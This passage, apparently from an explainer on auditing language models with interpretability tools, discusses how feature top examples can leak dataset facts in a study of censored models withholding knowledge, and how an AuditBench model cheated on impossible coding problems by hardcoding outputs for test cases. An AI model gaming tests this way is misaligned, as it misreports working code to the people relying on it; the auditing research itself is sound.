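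An auditor who reads a feature's top examples may also learn more about the dataset than about the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) looked for knowledge that language models have but withhold on sensitive Chinese topics. If a feature responds to protests, its top examples might include an article about the Tiananmen Square protests, and the auditor would learn the facts from the article whether or not the model knew them. The researchers therefore removed texts containing keywords for these topics before collecting examples. Two of the features that responded to a question about commemorating 4 June 1989 still turned out to concern protests.

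A good clue is useful only if the investigator follows it up. One of the models in *AuditBench* cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.
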